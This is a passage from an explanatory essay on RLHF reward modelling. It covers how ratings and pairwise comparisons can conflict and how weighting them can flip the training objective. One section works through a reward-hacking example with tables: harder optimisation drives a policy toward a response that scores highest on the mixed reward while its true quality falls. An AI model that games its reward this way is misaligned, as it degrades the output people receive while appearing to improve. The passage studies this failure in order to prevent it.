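Finally, the two formats may draw attention to different qualities. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) connects the problem to preference reversals, which the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported in 1971, where people chose A over B but gave B the higher number. On this view, people often form a preference while answering, based on whatever the question makes them notice. Similarly, an assertive or wordy style swayed the AI judges that Tripathi and colleagues tested far more in comparisons than in separate scores.

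Another test by Bansal and colleagues also suggests that seeing the other response affects ratings. They collected 1-to-7 ratings of both responses side by side and compared the resulting order with the order from separate ratings. The two orders disagreed on 58% of 500 pairs. Noise and ties must explain some of the disagreement, but the difference between rating and choosing can't explain any of it, because both orders came from ratings on the same scale.

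### How more data can reverse the objective

If people value different things in the two tasks, collecting more data makes each signal more precise without bringing them together. Suppose ratings favour answer A by 1.0, comparisons favour B by 0.5, and both figures are in the same unit. A developer fits one reward gap g, positive if A is better, by minimising

w(g − 1.0)² + (1 − w)(g + 0.5)²

where w is the share of the weight that goes to ratings. The best fit is the weighted average of 1.0 and −0.5:

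g = 1.5w − 0.5

The reward model therefore scores A higher if w is more than one third, and B higher if it is less. With 100 ratings and 300 comparisons, all weighted equally, w is 0.25 and B leads by 0.125. If the developer then collects 200 more ratings with the same average, w rises to 0.5 and A leads by 0.25. Training now pushes the policy toward A instead of B, although nobody has changed their mind. The standard error from the usual formula would also be smaller, because the formula treats all 600 judgements as measurements of one thing.

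Averaging each loss separately before adding them means that λ sets the overall balance, rather than the number of ratings. The balance can still vary between prompts, leaning towards what people value when rating if a prompt has many ratings and few comparisons, and towards what they value when comparing if the mix is reversed. Suppose people value accuracy when rating and style when comparing. The policy could then learn to be accurate about medicine and stylish about law only because the labelling team collected mostly ratings for medicine and mostly comparisons for law.

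The turning point also depends on how comparison units are converted to rating points. If one comparison unit equals two rating points, B's lead is 1.0 instead of 0.5, and A wins only if ratings get more than half the weight.

### What training does with a wrong signal

A reward that mixes two signals can look sensible on ordinary outputs and still give a bad one the highest score. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three responses, in which the reward is 60% true quality and 40% a spurious score. To apply the example here, we can suppose that ratings measure the true quality and comparisons measure only how confident a response sounds.

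| Response | Share of the starting model's outputs | True quality | Spurious score | Mixed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Response 3 is the worst and has the highest reward. A developer who checked the starting model's outputs would mostly see responses 1 and 2, which the mixture puts in the right order. What happens next depends on how hard training pushes. With the drift penalty τ used throughout RLHF, where a smaller τ allows more drift, the trained policy would have these averages:

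| | Share of response 3 | Average reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| τ = 0.05 | 5% | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| τ = 0.006 | 53% | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| τ = 0.002 | 99.9% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

Mild training improves true quality, mainly by replacing response 2 with response 1. Harder training then moves the policy to response 3, and true quality falls below its starting level while the reward keeps rising. The outcome is sensitive to the weights, since response 1 would have had the highest reward if true quality had carried 62% of the weight instead of 60%. A real policy also has far more than three options. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that it may produce responses unlike any in the reward model's training data, so a rare failure may be missing from the labelled data.

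This argument rests on arithmetic, and no published study appears to have tested it directly by training a policy with increasing optimisation pressure on ratings and comparisons known to conflict, while tracking true quality. The closest evidence is a best-of-n test of a reward model with two heads. Adding ratings made the comparison head harder to exploit, but the test did not deliberately make the signals conflict. Mixing could therefore reduce exploitation when each signal corrects the other's errors, but increase it when one signal rewards something that the other barely penalises.

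Bansal and colleagues tested what happens when training and testing use different formats. They trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses. People then judged the chosen responses against those of an older OpenAI model. When they judged by comparing, the win rate rose by 11.2 points with the comparison-trained reward model and 5.3 with the rating-trained one. When they judged by rating, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points respectively, so the large advantage of training on comparisons disappeared. In a further test with an AI judge, the researchers converted the ratings into pairs and used the same loss for both reward models. Each model still did better when tested in its own format, so the cause lies in the judgements rather than the loss. A team that tests its policy in only one format could mistake a match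 between formats for an improvement in quality.

### Checking for a common scale

The common-scale assumption is that ratings and comparisons reflect one utility in convertible units. The easiest way to test it is to fit a model to the ratings alone and measure how well it predicts held-out comparisons, then do the reverse. The result means little without a noise ceiling. Suppose the model fit to ratings predicts 62% of comparisons. If people asked to repeat a comparison give the same answer only 65% of the time, there is little left to explain, but if they do so 90% of the time, the result is strong evidence that the formats differ.

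The overall rate also counts every disagreement equally. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that, for AI judges, the comparisons that dominate measures of inconsistency are often those that matter least for recovering a ranking. One reversal between a safe answer and a dangerous one is more serious than ten reversals between nearly equal answers, which may be harmless. It makes sense to look first at pairs where ratings and comparisons both show a large gap, but in opposite directions.

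If the order mostly agrees, the next step is to fit the conversion between units instead of assuming it, and to check whether a curve predicts held-out judgements better than a straight line. Zhao and colleagues used a curve. If q is a painting's quality on the scale derived from comparisons, its converted score is

1 + 4 · σ(aq + b)

which flattens near 1 and 5, as one would expect if raters run out of grades. They fitted a and b to paintings on whose ratings the experts largely agreed. Two different ways of estimating q then gave almost identical scores, but both used the same curve and the same reference paintings, so their agreement doesn't show that the curve is right. No increasing curve can repair a reversed order, either.

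A fitted conversion may also fail to carry over to new annotators. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, give each worker s a reliability βₛ, so that

P(worker s prefers A to B) = σ(βₛ · (r(A) − r(B)))

Doubling every reward and halving every βₛ leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the spread of the rewards is fixed by convention. A conversion factor such as "2.2 units per star" also depends on how careful the workers were.

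A more direct test compares two models on held-out data. One gives each answer a single utility, and the other gives it separate utilities for ratings and for comparisons. The second will always fit the training data at least as well, so the models have to be compared on how well they predict new judgements. This test is weak with small samples, so finding no difference in a small dataset is not evidence that ratings and comparisons share a scale. In the example where the two signals differ by 1.5, suppose four people rate each answer, with a typical error of one point, and 40 people compare the two. The difference would be only about 1.9 standard errors, and most answers in real datasets get far fewer judgements. Pooling many pairs helps if the formats differ systematically, for instance if comparisons always favour longer answers.

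If annotators use the rating scale differently, the model needs separate thresholds between grades for each annotator, so that one person's 5 can represent the same utility as another's 3. Estimating these thresholds requires many ratings per person, and different people must rate some of the same answers, or else the model can't distinguish a harsh rater from a bad batch of answers.

Thresholds don't help if annotators understand the question differently. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both can still answer consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that repeating the questions won't reveal the difference. They suggest testing whether different groups respond differently to the same item, or asking annotators how they interpret the criteria.

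None of these tests shows which format is right. If raters attend to accuracy and people making comparisons attend to style, both groups may be reporting honestly, and the developer has to decide which quality the policy should pursue. Outside evidence, such as fact-checks of the answers that win comparisons but get low ratings, can help the developer decide.

When only the units are in doubt, a developer can use methods that rely only on the order of the options, such as the bandit algorithms that eliminate poor options through either signal. These methods don't help in the example with A and B, where ratings and comparisons give different orders.

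### Disagreement as information

Some researchers think disagreement is worth keeping. If it is most common when two answers are close, it can identify pairs where the reward model's predictions should be less confident. The 2023 data give this some support. The average gap in ratings was 1.58 points when people's ratings and comparisons favoured the same response, and 1.28 when they favoured different ones. That difference is small, however, and disagreement alone is a poor guide to whether two answers are close.

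Disagreement may also reflect a real division of opinion. In *Diverging Preferences* (2024), annotators favoured different responses in 24% of the HelpSteer2 examples, even after the researchers excluded cases where everyone's preference was slight or absent. A single averaged reward would hide this division.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept part of this argument. If someone chooses A in 75% of contexts, that is a weak preference, and training on it can be reasonable. But they distinguish it from having no preference, and from choices that change with wording or presentation order, which the reward model shouldn't learn. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Removing annotators is therefore a substantive choice about what to train for, and the flips don't show that the new verdicts are better.

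A developer has to store ratings and comparisons separately to use their disagreement as information. Suppose each format gives a score gap between responses A and B, with positive gaps favouring A. With equal weights, gaps of 1.0 and −0.5 average to 0.25, and so do two gaps of 0.25. If both gaps are 0.25, both formats support a small preference for A. If the gaps are 1.0 and −0.5, the formats disagree about which response is better, and the reward model should output high uncertainty. The developer should then collect explanations from annotators who have seen both judgements, since more ratings would only move the average.
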